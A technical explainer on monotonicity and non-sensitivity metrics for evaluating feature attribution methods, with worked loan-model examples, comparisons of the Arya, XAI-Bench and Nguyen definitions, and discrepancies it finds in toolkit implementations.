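# Monotonicity and Non-Sensitivity as Metrics for Feature Attribution Methods

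## Feature attribution and the problem of checking it

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of machine learning models. Given a trained model and one input, an attribution method scores each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) by its importance to the model's output. Monotonicity and non-sensitivity metrics evaluate these scores. Monotonicity metrics test whether the order of the scores matches how adding or removing features changes the output. Non-sensitivity metrics test whether the features scored zero are the ones that have no influence on the output.

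### A loan model with three inputs

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

score = 50 + 6 × income − 4 × debt

where income and debt are in tens of thousands of dollars. The model also receives the last digit of the applicant's phone number, but the formula makes no use of it. The digit is therefore a dummy feature, an input whose value never changes the output, whatever the other inputs are.

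An applicant with an income of 5, a debt of 2 and a phone number digit of 7 scores 72. The average applicant, with an income of 4.5 and a debt of 3, scores 65. An attribution for the first applicant is a list of three numbers, one per input. One natural attribution is (3, 4, 0), which means that 3 of the 7 points above the average come from the higher income, 4 from the lower debt and none from the phone number. Other attribution methods give different numbers.

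Gradient methods score a feature by how fast the output would change if the feature moved slightly from its current value. They miss any feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, although *x* accounts for the whole output.

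Input times gradient multiplies that slope by the feature's value. For a linear model, this is the coefficient times the value, which practitioners regularly inspect when they debug a prediction.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, starts from a reference input *x′* and moves in a straight line to the actual input *x*. It averages the gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

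$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \Delta_i \int_0^1 \partial_i f(x' + t\Delta)\,dt, \qquad \Delta = x - x'$$

Here Δ is the step from the reference to the input, *t* is the fraction of that step covered, and ∂ᵢ*f* is the partial derivative of *f* with respect to feature *i*. The scores add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*), the difference between the outputs at the input and at the reference.

Shapley-value methods use a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. They add features to the input one at a time, credit each feature with the resulting change in output, and average that credit over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, united several such methods under the name SHAP.

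*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which scores features using a local surrogate. LIME makes many altered copies of the input and runs the model on them. It then fits the surrogate, a simple model (typically linear with few terms), to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The surrogate's coefficients are the scores.

Occlusion covers part of the input and records how far the output falls. It slides a patch across an image, and it can replace a table's columns one at a time.

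Class activation maps work only on convolutional networks, a common design for image models. These networks register patterns in coarse internal grids. The method weights each grid by its relevance to the predicted class and adds the grids up into a heat map. Grad-CAM, the best-known version, gets the weights from gradients. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the result is usually a map of an internal layer stretched to the size of the image, so it does not divide the output among the pixels.

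Most of these methods need only a line of arithmetic on the loan model. The table omits LIME because its scores depend on its sampling settings, and class activation maps because they do not apply here.

| Method | Income | Debt | Phone digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6 | −4 | 0 |
| Input times gradient | 30 | −8 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from the average applicant | 3 | 4 | 0 |
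| Shapley values, average applicant as reference | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Occlusion, replacing each value by its average | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Every method assigns the phone digit an attribution of zero. Their results differ on which of the other two features matters more, and even on whether the applicant's debt helped or hurt, although all the arithmetic is correct.

The last three rows agree only because the model is linear. They would differ for a lender that pays out the smaller of the sum requested and the value of the collateral, if an applicant requests 1 with collateral worth 3. Sundararajan and colleagues use this function, min(*x*₁, *x*₂), to compare their method, integrated gradients, with Shapley values. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attribute the whole loan to the request, (1, 0), because the request is the smaller amount all along the path from the baseline. Shapley values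 split the loan evenly, (½, ½). Occlusion gives (1, 1), since setting either number to zero reduces the loan to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring their own answer to the Shapley answer is "somewhat subjective".

### Why checking is hard

Attributions are hard to check because there is usually no known correct answer to compare them with. The loan formula is short enough that anyone can see the phone digit has no effect, but nobody can see this by reading the parameters of a network that has millions of them. The min example adds a worse difficulty, because the whole formula is known and different methods still give different answers about what each input contributed. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) make both points in *Quantus*, a paper on a software toolkit for evaluating explanations. They say that explanation tasks generally lack ground-truth data and that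 no definition of a "correct" explanation is universally accepted.

Human judgement is a poor substitute because people judge whether an attribution is plausible, while evaluators mostly want faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model computes. If a fault in training had led the bank's model to reward high phone digits, a faithful attribution would have to give the digit a large score, and a loan officer would probably dismiss it as nonsense. Image tests that measure how much of the attribution falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object have the same problem. Sundararajan and colleagues show a picture of a cabbage butterfly in which the leaf under the insect also gets credit. The leaf may well have helped the network reach its answer, but the box test would penalise the method for crediting it.

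Evaluators therefore change the input, watch the output, and compare the results with the scores. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, built two such tests into IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit. One removes each feature in turn, putting it back before removing the next. The other, which they call monotonicity, starts from an input with no information and adds the features step by step. They present both tests as proxies, with human evaluation as the gold standard.

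A serious objection to the whole approach is that when the output drops after someone greys out part of an image, that part may have mattered, or the network may be behaving erratically because it has never seen a half-grey image. Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could separate errors caused by the artificial inputs, a misbehaving model and a misbehaving attribution method. (They worry less about linear and logistic models, which are too simple to react strangely.) They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that one can prove a method has. One of them, Sensitivity(b), requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

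Axioms do not settle which attribution is correct either. Integrated gradients and Shapley values with a fixed reference both satisfy Sensitivity(b) and add up to the right total, yet they rank the two inputs of the min function differently. A proof about a method also doesn't guarantee that the numbers from a particular run are accurate, since most implementations approximate an integral or sample from a huge number of feature subsets, but interventions at least test those numbers.

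### Taking a feature away

Most models cannot run with an input missing, so an evaluator who removes a feature has to replace it with a reference value, called the baseline, such as zero, the average or, for images, black. Many attribution methods also need a baseline, and the choice can change their scores a good deal. If integrated gradients started from an applicant with no income and no debt, the scores for the loan would change from (3, 4, 0) to (30, −8, 0). Income would then matter more than debt, and debt would count against the applicant instead of in their favour. Both results are correct, because a debt of 20,000 dollars helps the application compared with the average debt but hurts it compared with no debt.

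The removal rule determines how a feature's value is taken away. The simplest rule replaces the value with a fixed baseline. Another draws replacement values from a distribution and averages the model's outputs. For income, the evaluator must decide whether to draw from all applicants or only from those who resemble this one in the remaining features. A third rule trains a new model without the feature. Lundberg and Lee describe an older Shapley method that does this for every subset of features, which would require eight models for the loan. Retraining also produces a different model from the one being studied, and the new model can learn to compensate for the missing feature. Researchers still disagree about which rule is right.

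With a removal rule in place one can measure a marginal effect: the change in output when one feature is added to, or removed from, a given set of present features. In symbols, if *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in *S* are present, the marginal effect of feature *i* is

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

A feature's marginal effect can depend on the set *S* of features already present. With zero as the baseline, adding the collateral to an empty application changes the payout by 0, but adding it to an application that already contains the request changes the payout by 1. The linear loan model is simpler because each feature has the same marginal effect whatever else is present.

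### Comparing two orders

Scores and measured effects may come in different units, so evaluators often compare only their order. The standard tool is the Spearman rank correlation. Rank the features by score, rank them again by effect, and take the difference *d* between the two ranks of each feature. For *n* features without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Take four features, A to D.

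| Feature | Score | Rank by score | Measured effect | Rank by effect | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 3 | 0.20 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give −1. Because ρ depends only on the ranks, it would still be 0.8 if B's effect were 70 instead of 0.70. When features tie, as several features with a score of zero do, each takes the average of the ranks they share, and ρ is then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation of the two lists of ranks.

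A value of 0.8 can arise by chance when there are only four features. Of the 24 possible orders, 4 score 0.8 or better, so random scores would do as well one time in six. With hundreds of features, the same value would be very hard to reach by chance.

Spearman correlation can also compare two explanations. Sarpong and Commey cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues tested six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median Spearman correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. When two explanations rank the features differently, at most one ranking can match a given set of measured effects, so it is worth finding out which, if either, does.

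### Order and zeros

The remaining questions for any attribution are whether the order of its scores matches the order of the features' effects, and whether the features with zero scores are the ones without influence.

In *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020) turned monotonicity and non-sensitivity into metrics. Their premise is that a feature's importance should be proportional to how imprecise the prediction would be if the feature's value were unknown. Their monotonicity metric is the Spearman correlation between the sizes of the attribution scores and that imprecision. Their non-sensitivity metric counts the features that have a zero score but influence the prediction, or a nonzero score but no influence. Arya and colleagues' monotonicity test has the same name but is calculated differently.

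An attribution can do well on one question and badly on the other. Suppose we remove a feature from the loan model by setting it to its average, and the resulting effects are 3 for income, 4 for debt and 0 for the phone digit. The scores (9, 2, 0) correctly give the phone digit zero but wrongly rank income above debt. The scores (3, 4, 1) rank all three features correctly but give the phone digit a nonzero score, even though it has no effect.

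### Two confusions of name

The word "monotonicity" also describes models. A model is monotone in a feature if increasing that feature never lowers the output, or if it never raises the output. Chen (2023), in *Can I Trust the Explanations?*, gives an example from credit scoring, where the predicted probability of default should not go down when an applicant has one more overdue payment. This is a property of the model and doesn't depend on any attribution. The loan formula above is monotone in both income and debt, but that doesn't help us decide whether (9, 2, 0) is a good explanation of it.

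Chen also discusses demand individual monotonicity, an axiom requiring that if a model is monotonically increasing in a feature, raising that feature's value while the baseline and everything else stay fixed must not lower its score. Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy the axiom, but integrated gradients do not. Chen's counterexample is *f* = *x*₁*x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) with a baseline of (0, 0). When *x*₂ stays at 1 and *x*₁ rises from 1 to 3, the output rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the Shapley score of *x*₁ rises from 0.25 to 0.375, but its integrated-gradients score falls from 0.25 to about 0.19. Because the axiom compares one feature's score across two inputs, while monotonicity metrics compare the scores of different features within a single input, a violation of the axiom is not in itself a bad result on those metrics.

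"Sensitivity" causes the other mix-up. Max-Sensitivity, a measure from Yeh and colleagues (2019), is the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance *r*. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, a survey of how papers use one term for different quantities, write it as

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|E(f, x') - E(f, x)\|$$

where *E*(*f*, *x*) is the explanation of model *f* at input *x*. It measures stability. Non-sensitivity is not its opposite, despite the name, and the history of the word doesn't help: Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez took it from the philosophers Ylikoski and Kuorikoski, who meant by it how robust an explanation is to unimportant details. Hedström and colleagues keep robustness measures in a category of their own and list the metrics of Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez under other headings, among them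 faithfulness and axiomatic properties.

Lower is better for both measures, and a method can score perfectly on one but not the other. A program that returned the scores (1, 1, 1) for every loan applicant would have a Max-Sensitivity of zero because its explanations never change, but it would still give weight to the phone digit. Conversely, Subhash and colleagues note that a faithful explanation of a quickly changing function may also have to change quickly.

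## Monotonicity: the definitions and what follows from them

Three different calculations are called monotonicity. Each replaces some of a model's input features and compares the resulting outputs with the order of the attribution scores, but they differ in which features they replace and which quantities they compare. The same attribution can get the best possible result on one and the worst on another.

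### Arya monotonicity

Arya and colleagues took their test from a 2019 paper by Luss and colleagues on contrastive explanations. The test applies to classifiers and has four steps.

1. Give every feature a base value that carries no information, such as zero for the pixels of a greyscale image. Record the probability of the class that the attribution explains.
2. Keep only the features with positive scores and sort them from least to most important.
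3. Restore these features to their actual values one after another, leaving each in place, and record the class probability each time.
4. Pass the attribution if the probability rises at every step. Otherwise fail it.

Let *S*ₖ be the *k* lowest of the *m* positive scorers, and let *v*(*S*) again be the output when only the features in *S* are present. The attribution passes if

$$v(\emptyset) \le v(S_1) \le v(S_2) \le \dots \le v(S_m)$$

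Arya and colleagues do not specify whether a step that leaves the probability unchanged counts as a failure. The inequality here allows such a step. They also say that the probabilities should rise provided that the features are independent and positively correlated with the decision.

### XAI-Bench monotonicity

In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library of artificial datasets and evaluation metrics. They too credit Luss and colleagues for their monotonicity metric, but calculate something else.

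1. Sort all *D* features from most to least important.
2. Start with no feature known. The output is then the model's average prediction.
3. Reveal the features in sorted order. After each one, draw the features that are still missing from their distribution given the known ones, and average the model's predictions.
4. Record the size of the change at each step.
5. Report the share of consecutive pairs in which the earlier change is the larger.

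If *Tᵢ* is the set of the *i* most important features, then

$$\delta_i = v(T_{i+1}) - v(T_i), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{i=0}^{D-2} \mathbb{I}\big(|\delta_i| \ge |\delta_{i+1}|\big)$$

where the indicator 𝕀 is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. This formula follows the verbal definition that Liu and colleagues give. Their printed formula has ≤ in place of ≥, which counts the opposite. For the function *f* = 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*, with all inputs equal to 1 and zero standing in for missing features, the ranking *a*, *b*, *c* produces changes of 3, 2 and 1. It scores 1 on the verbal definition and 0 on the printed formula. The verbal definition is presumably the intended one, since Liu and colleagues treat higher scores as better.

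They also don't specify whether "most important" means the highest signed score or the largest absolute score. Take *f* = 3*a* + 2*b* − 4*c* and the scores (3, 2, −4). Sorting by absolute score gives changes of 4, 3 and 2, which is a perfect result. Sorting by signed score puts *c* last, so the changes are 3, 2 and 4 and the result is only ½.

### Nguyen monotonicity

Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez start with the complete input and make one feature at a time unknown, rather than building up an input from nothing.

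1. Hold every feature except *i* at its actual value.
2. Draw many values for feature *i* from its distribution, run the model on each, and average the loss between these predictions and the original one.
3. Put feature *i* back and repeat with the next feature.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the absolute attributions and the average losses.

In symbols, with ℓ for the loss and **x**₋ᵢ for all the features except *i*,

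$$e_i = \mathbb{E}_{X_i}\big[\ell\big(f(\mathbf{x}),\, f(\mathbf{x}_{-i}, X_i)\big)\big], \qquad \text{score} = \rho_S\big(|\mathbf{a}|, \mathbf{e}\big)$$

The draws may or may not depend on the values of the other features. According to Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, the main difference from Arya monotonicity is that their metric measures how uncertain the prediction becomes rather than a drop in probability. They also point out that a suitable loss extends the metric to regression.

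For a linear model with squared error as the loss, the expected loss has a simple form:

$$e_i = w_i^2\left[\sigma_i^2 + (x_i - \mu_i)^2\right]$$

Here *wᵢ* is the coefficient, and μᵢ and σᵢ are the feature's mean and standard deviation. A feature can therefore matter a lot even when its value is close to the average, if it varies widely across the data. In the loan model, suppose income has a standard deviation of 2 and debt has one of 1. The applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 2 has expected losses of 36 × (4 + 0.25) = 153 for income, 16 × (1 + 1) = 32 for debt and 0 for the phone digit. The gradient scores (6, −4, 0) match this order in absolute value and get a correlation of 1. Shapley values and integrated gradients measured from the average applicant, (3, 4, 0), rank debt above income and get 0.5. Those scores explain how this applicant differs from the average one, whereas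 the metric measures the expected loss from not knowing each value.

### Adding and removing features

Some evaluators add features to a baseline and others remove them from the complete input. Suppose an attribution ranks *a* above *b* above *c*. Adding the least important first takes the model through the sets

∅ → {*c*} → {*b*, *c*} → {*a*, *b*, *c*}

and removing the most important first takes it through

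{*a*, *b*, *c*} → {*b*, *c*} → {*c*} → ∅

These are the same inputs in reverse order, so if both procedures use the same removal rule, they give the same numbers for any model. An evaluator could equally well run Arya's test backwards, starting from its last input, where the positively scored features have their actual values and all the others have their base values. Removing the positively scored features one by one, from highest ranked to lowest, should then never raise the probability.

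Adding the most important features first is a different test, which runs the model on {*a*} and {*a*, *b*}. Removing the least important features first gives the same sets in reverse order. Arya and XAI-Bench monotonicity therefore use different partial inputs, even for the same attribution.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, derive a similar identity for insertion and deletion curves, which plot how well the model's output is preserved as features are added or removed. If both curves use the same masking rule, the area under the insertion curve is 1 minus the area under the deletion curve. Their text describes removing features in order of decreasing relevance, but their formula for the deletion curve removes the least relevant features first, so the identity applies to that order. It does not apply under the standard practice, which they follow,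 of blurring missing pixels for insertion and setting them to zero for deletion.

### What the three metrics make of one additive function

This example again uses *f* = 3*a* + 2*b* + *c*, with zero as the baseline and all inputs equal to 1. Here *f* is a score that a classifier converts into a probability using a strictly increasing function. The three features have the same distribution, so their expected losses are in the order *a*, *b*, *c*. All scores are positive. The table gives the result for each possible ranking, with XAI-Bench monotonicity applied to *f* itself.

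| Ranking, most important first | *f* as features are added, least important first | Arya | XAI-Bench | Nguyen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* (correct) | 0, 1, 3, 6 | pass | 1 | 1 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 0, 2, 3, 6 | pass | ½ | 0.5 |
| *b*, *a*, *c* | 0, 1, 4, 6 | pass | ½ | 0.5 |
| *b*, *c*, *a* | 0, 3, 4, 6 | pass | ½ | −0.5 |
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 0, 2, 5, 6 | pass | ½ | −0.5 |
| *c*, *b*, *a* (reversed) | 0, 3, 5, 6 | pass | 0 | −1 |

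Every ranking passes Arya's test, including the reversed one. In an additive model, each feature changes the output by the same amount whatever else is present, so the test only checks whether any feature with a positive score lowers the output, regardless of ranking. For *f* = 3*a* + 2*b* − *c*, an attribution that gave *c* a positive score would fail wherever it ranked *c*. But the scores (1, 0, 0) would pass for either function, because the test skips features with a score of zero.

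Nguyen monotonicity has the opposite weakness. It uses the absolute values of the attribution scores, so the scores (−3, −2, −1) for the function 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* get a perfect 1 even though every sign is wrong.

When features interact, the ranking can affect the result of Arya's test, but a wrong ranking may pass where the correct one fails. Take *f* = 2*b* − *a* + 3*ab*, again with zero as the baseline and both inputs equal to 1. Alone, *a* lowers the output to −1 and *b* raises it to 2. Together they raise it to 4. Shapley values and integrated gradients both give *a* a score of 0.5 and *b* a score of 3.5, while occlusion and input times gradient both give 2 and 5. All four methods therefore rank *b* above *a*. This ranking fails Arya's test because adding *a* first takes the output from 0 to −1. The wrong ranking passes because adding *b* first takes the output from 0 to 2 and then to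 4. Arya and colleagues attach a condition that excludes this case, but users cannot easily check that condition on a neural network.

### Why Arya's test is strict in high dimension

An attribution fails if the probability falls at even one step. Suppose each step has a 0.99 chance of raising the probability, independently of the others. An input with 10 features then passes with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. (An implementation that ignored the step away from the baseline would make nine comparisons, and the pass rate would be about 91%.) With 1,000 features, the pass rate is about 0.004%. For a 224 × 224 image scored pixel by pixel, it is about 10⁻²¹⁹. Dividing the same image into 196 square patches would raise it to 14%.

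For half of all 1,000-feature inputs to pass, each step must succeed with a probability of about 0.9993. A single pixel usually has a tiny effect on a large network, so a slight irregularity in the network's response would be enough to make one step in a thousand go the wrong way.

AIX360, the toolkit that Arya and colleagues released, includes an easy example with only four features. Its developers trained a random forest to identify irises from four measurements and explained the predictions with LIME. They used zero as the base value for each measurement, so the test starts from values that are impossible for a real flower. The explanations passed for 83.3% of the test flowers, and the developers concluded that LIME's explanations were "fairly good". If the four steps are independent, that pass rate corresponds to a success rate of 95.5% per step. At the same rate per step, only about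 1% of inputs with 100 features would pass, so a pass rate is hard to interpret without the number of features.

### Neighbours and whole rankings

XAI-Bench monotonicity uses the ranking but compares each feature only with the one ranked just below it. This makes little difference with three features, so this example uses six, which contribute 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 to an additive model.

| Contributions in attributed order | Share of neighbours in order | Spearman correlation with the true order |
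|---|---|---|
| 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1, 6, 5, 4 | 0.8 | −0.54 |
| 5, 6, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.4 | 0.83 |

The attribution in the middle row places the three weakest features above the three strongest. It still scores 0.8, because only one pair of neighbours is out of order. The one in the bottom row places every feature within one place of its correct rank but scores 0.4. Someone who looks only at the top three features would do much better with the bottom row, where they are 5, 6 and 3.

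Liu and colleagues recommend the metric when the main question is the cumulative effect of adding features, and they expect it to perform comparatively well when features are correlated. The neighbour problem doesn't contradict that advice, since it concerns only how the metric condenses the measured changes into one number. An evaluator could run the same experiment and report the Spearman correlation between each feature's position and the size of the change from adding it. That would lower the value in the middle row and raise the one in the bottom row.

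### What random scores earn

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a random attribution would get. For *n* features without ties, the Spearman correlation averages zero over all possible orders, with a standard deviation of 1/√(*n* − 1), which is 0.33 for 10 features and 0.03 for 1,000.

In an additive model without ties, a random order puts any two neighbours in the right order half the time, so XAI-Bench monotonicity has a chance level of ½. The standard deviation for a single input is

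$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{12}}$$

or about 0.18 with five features. Ties raise the chance level, since two neighbours with no effect satisfy the inequality whichever comes first. If *u* of the *n* features have no effect, the chance level becomes

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{u(u-1)}{2n(n-1)}$$

One of XAI-Bench's artificial datasets has five features, two of which are not used in the formula for the label. If the features were independent and a model had learned this formula exactly, the two unused features alone would raise the chance level to 0.55. Ties between the first two features, whose contributions are often equal in size, would raise it further. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, random attribution scores averaged between 0.525 and 0.537 on this metric. A method that scores 0.55 is therefore barely better than random, although 0.55 would be a respectable Spearman correlation.

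Arya's test has no general chance level. In the additive example, every random ranking of positive scores passes. Now suppose that *h* features in an additive model lower the output and that a random score is positive half the time. An attribution then passes only if none of those *h* features gets a positive score, which happens with probability 2⁻ʰ. With three such features the pass rate is 12.5%, compared with 100% when there are none.

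Because these levels depend so much on the model, it is safer to measure them. *BEExAI* (Sithakoul, Meftah and Feutry, 2024), a paper on a benchmark library for tabular data, compares each real method with a control explainer on the same metrics. The control's attributions are random values within the range of the real method's scores.

### Saturation

Classifiers often calculate an unbounded score, the logit, and convert it into a probability with the logistic function

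$$\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid curve that maps the logit to a probability flattens as the probability approaches 1. Suppose the logit starts at zero, so the probability starts at 0.5, and three features contribute 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to the logit.

| Contributions in the order added | Probability | Gains in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.500, 0.731, 0.891, 0.964 | 0.231, 0.160, 0.074 |
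| 1.2, 1.1, 1.0 | 0.500, 0.769, 0.909, 0.964 | 0.269, 0.140, 0.056 |

The top row adds the weakest feature first, so in an additive model each gain should be larger than the one before. Here the gains shrink even though the ranking is correct, and a test that adds features in increasing order and rewards growing gains would give this attribution a score of 0. The bottom row adds the strongest feature first, and the gains shrink as expected, but they also shrink in the other four orders. XAI-Bench monotonicity, which adds features in decreasing order and rewards shrinking gains, therefore gives all six rankings a perfect score, so its chance level in this model is 1 instead of ½.

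Saturation can hide very large differences between features. If the weakest feature contributes 1.0, the next one added must contribute more than 2.2 to produce a bigger gain in probability. Once one feature raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.75, no later feature can match that gain, however strong, because only 0.25 remains.

Measuring the logit solves the problem here, since the gains are then 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 regardless of the order in which the features are added. Comparing the features from the same starting point also works. Setting one feature at a time to zero, with the other two present, lowers the probability by 0.074 for the strongest feature, 0.064 for the middle one and 0.056 for the weakest. These effects are all small, but their order is correct. Nguyen monotonicity also measures every feature against the same complete input, so a feature's position in the sequence cannot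 distort it.

### An attribution that scores 1 by construction

Despite this advantage, Nguyen monotonicity is circular, because it treats the expected losses *e*₁, …, *eₙ* as the correct attributions. An attribution method could calculate those losses and report them as its scores. Its Spearman correlation with them would then be 1, apart from sampling error, on every model and every input where the losses are not all equal. This result would not test the method, because the metric would only be comparing the losses with themselves.

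Such a method would be a variant of single-feature occlusion that uses random draws instead of a fixed baseline and a loss instead of the drop in output. Ordinary occlusion is similar, so it starts with an advantage over methods that also measure features in other contexts.

The advantage matters most when two features can stand in for each other. Let

*f* = 4 max(*a*, *b*) + *c*

with all three inputs equal to 1 and each input equally likely to be 0 or 1 in the data. Making *a* unknown changes nothing while *b* is still 1, and the reverse is also true. The expected losses are therefore zero for *a* and *b* and, with absolute error, 0.5 for *c*. Occlusion with a baseline of zero gives (0, 0, 1) and scores 1. Shapley values give (2, 2, 1), which divides the 4 points from *a* and *b* equally between them. They score −1, the worst possible result, for giving most of the credit to the two features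 that produce 4 of the 5 points.

The scores (0, 0, 1) correctly reflect that removing *a* alone does not change the prediction, but someone who concluded from them that only *c* mattered would be badly mistaken. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez state that the metric accounts only for individual features. To cover interactions, they propose a separate measure called effective complexity, which is the smallest number of top-ranked features that, when held at their actual values, keep the expected loss below a chosen tolerance while the other features vary. A low monotonicity score for a method such as Shapley values may therefore reflect a poor attribution or an interaction between features, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

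### Can one ranking hold at every size?

Møller and colleagues raise a broader objection. They ask which *n* features best preserve the model's output when everything else is masked, and write *T\*ₙ* for that best set. If the best sets are nested,

$$T^*_1 \subset T^*_2 \subset \dots \subset T^*_d$$

then a single ranking can supply the best set at every size, and maximising the area under the insertion curve finds it. They call this property monotonicity as well, but it belongs to the model and the input, and no attribution enters into it. They consider it "arguably unrealistic for many real world models". Yet anyone who shows a single heat map of relative importance assumes it implicitly, they argue, since otherwise one would need a different map for each number of features.

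A small interaction can break the nesting. Let *f* = 3*a* + 4*bc*, with all inputs equal to 1 and a baseline of zero. Neither *b* nor *c* affects *f* when the other is at its baseline.

| Features present | Best set | Best output | Output under ranking *a*, *b*, *c* | Output under ranking *b*, *c*, *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {*a*} | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | {*b*, *c*} | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | {*a*, *b*, *c*} | 7 | 7 | 7 |

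The best single feature is not in the best pair, so every ranking is wrong for at least one of the two sizes. The same conflict arises if we replace the 3 with any number between 0 and 4. The ranking *a*, *b*, *c* has the larger area under the insertion curve, with outputs that average 4.3 against 3.7, but choosing it is a compromise between sizes.

Existing methods rank the features differently. Shapley values give (3, 2, 2) and put *a* first, which is right for one feature. Occlusion gives (3, 4, 4) and puts *b* and *c* first, which is right for two. Both pass Arya's test if a step without change is allowed, and both score ½ on XAI-Bench monotonicity. If each input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, occlusion scores 1 on Nguyen monotonicity and Shapley values score −1.

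The objection holds for anyone who uses an attribution to choose the top *n* features, or who evaluates it by adding features in order. It does not apply to every attribution map. For example, the Shapley scores (3, 2, 2) divide a total of 7 among three features, and that division is correct by the Shapley definition whether or not the best feature sets are nested.

Even if the best sets were always nested, some methods could not produce them. In the earlier function 4 max(*a*, *b*) + *c*, the sets {*a*}, {*a*, *c*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*} are nested and best at each size, with outputs of 4, 5 and 5. To produce these sets, a ranking must place *c* between *a* and *b*. But *a* and *b* are interchangeable, so a method that gives interchangeable features equal scores cannot place *c* between them.

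### What the software calculates

AIX360's *Metrics* page documents a function that takes a model, one row of data, the attribution scores and the base values, and returns True if the relationship is monotonic. Averaging the results over many rows gives a pass rate, as in the iris example. trustML, another Python library, wraps the same function and averages its results for LIME explanations.

The documentation describes adding each attribute in order of increasing importance, without the restriction to positive scores that Arya and colleagues state in their paper. In the iris example, the developers pass all of LIME's weights to the function, including the negative ones. The restriction can change whether an attribution passes. For *f* = 3*a* + 2*b* − *c*, the correct scores (3, 2, −1) pass if the evaluator leaves out *c*. If the evaluator includes *c*, it is added first because it has the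 lowest score, the output drops from 0 to −1, and the correct attribution fails.

Quantus, the toolkit from Hedström and colleagues, has two monotonicity metrics, which its *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists as Monotonicity-Arya and Monotonicity-Nguyen. The toolkit's page on PyPI, the Python package index, describes the Arya metric as replacing each feature of a sorted attribution vector, again without mentioning signs. A result reported only as "Quantus monotonicity" could be either a pass rate or a rank correlation.

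BEExAI, a library by Sithakoul and colleagues, cites Liu and colleagues for its version of monotonicity. The docstring, the description at the top of the code, does not match what the code does. According to the docstring, the function adds the least important features first, one by one, and counts the steps at which the gain grows. The code takes a list with the most important features first and adds them in that order.

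The two versions still reward the same ranking in a simple additive model. The code records the gap between each partial prediction and the full one instead of comparing predictions directly. This gap shrinks as features are added, so the differences between successive gaps are the gains with a minus sign. A ≤ between two of these negative numbers selects the steps at which the gain becomes smaller, as it should when the order starts with the most important feature. The two versions disagree on the saturated classifier, where the procedure in the docstring would give all six rankings 0 and the code gives all six 1.

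The code also uses the raw prediction for the baseline as the first point of the curve, although every later point is a gap to the full prediction. For *f* = 3*a* + 2*b* + *c* and the correct ranking, the gaps should be 6, 3, 1 and 0, with differences of −3, −2 and −1 and a score of 1. The code instead produces 0, 3, 1 and 0, with differences of 3, −2 and −1, so the first comparison fails and the correct ranking scores ½.

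This hardly matters for a binary classifier with a baseline probability of 0.5, because the correct gap is also close to 0.5 when the full prediction is confident. With ten classes, a baseline probability of 0.1 and a full prediction of 0.95, the first point is 0.1 when it should be 0.85. Sithakoul and colleagues use the zero baseline in their benchmark because it tends to bring a neural network's prediction close to zero. For a regression model with positive predictions, this makes the discrepancy about as large as the full prediction. When the first comparison fails for every method, the maximum score with ten features falls to 8/9, and the chance level also falls.

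In regression, the code takes the absolute value of each gap, which penalises features that move the output in opposite directions. For *f* = 3*a* − 2*b* with both inputs equal to 1, the full prediction is 1. Adding *a* takes the output from 0 to 3, so the gap from the full prediction grows from 1 to 2. Adding *b* then reduces it to 0. The correct ranking scores 0 because the gap grew at the first step, although its changes of 3 and 2 are in decreasing order and would score 1 on XAI-Bench monotonicity.

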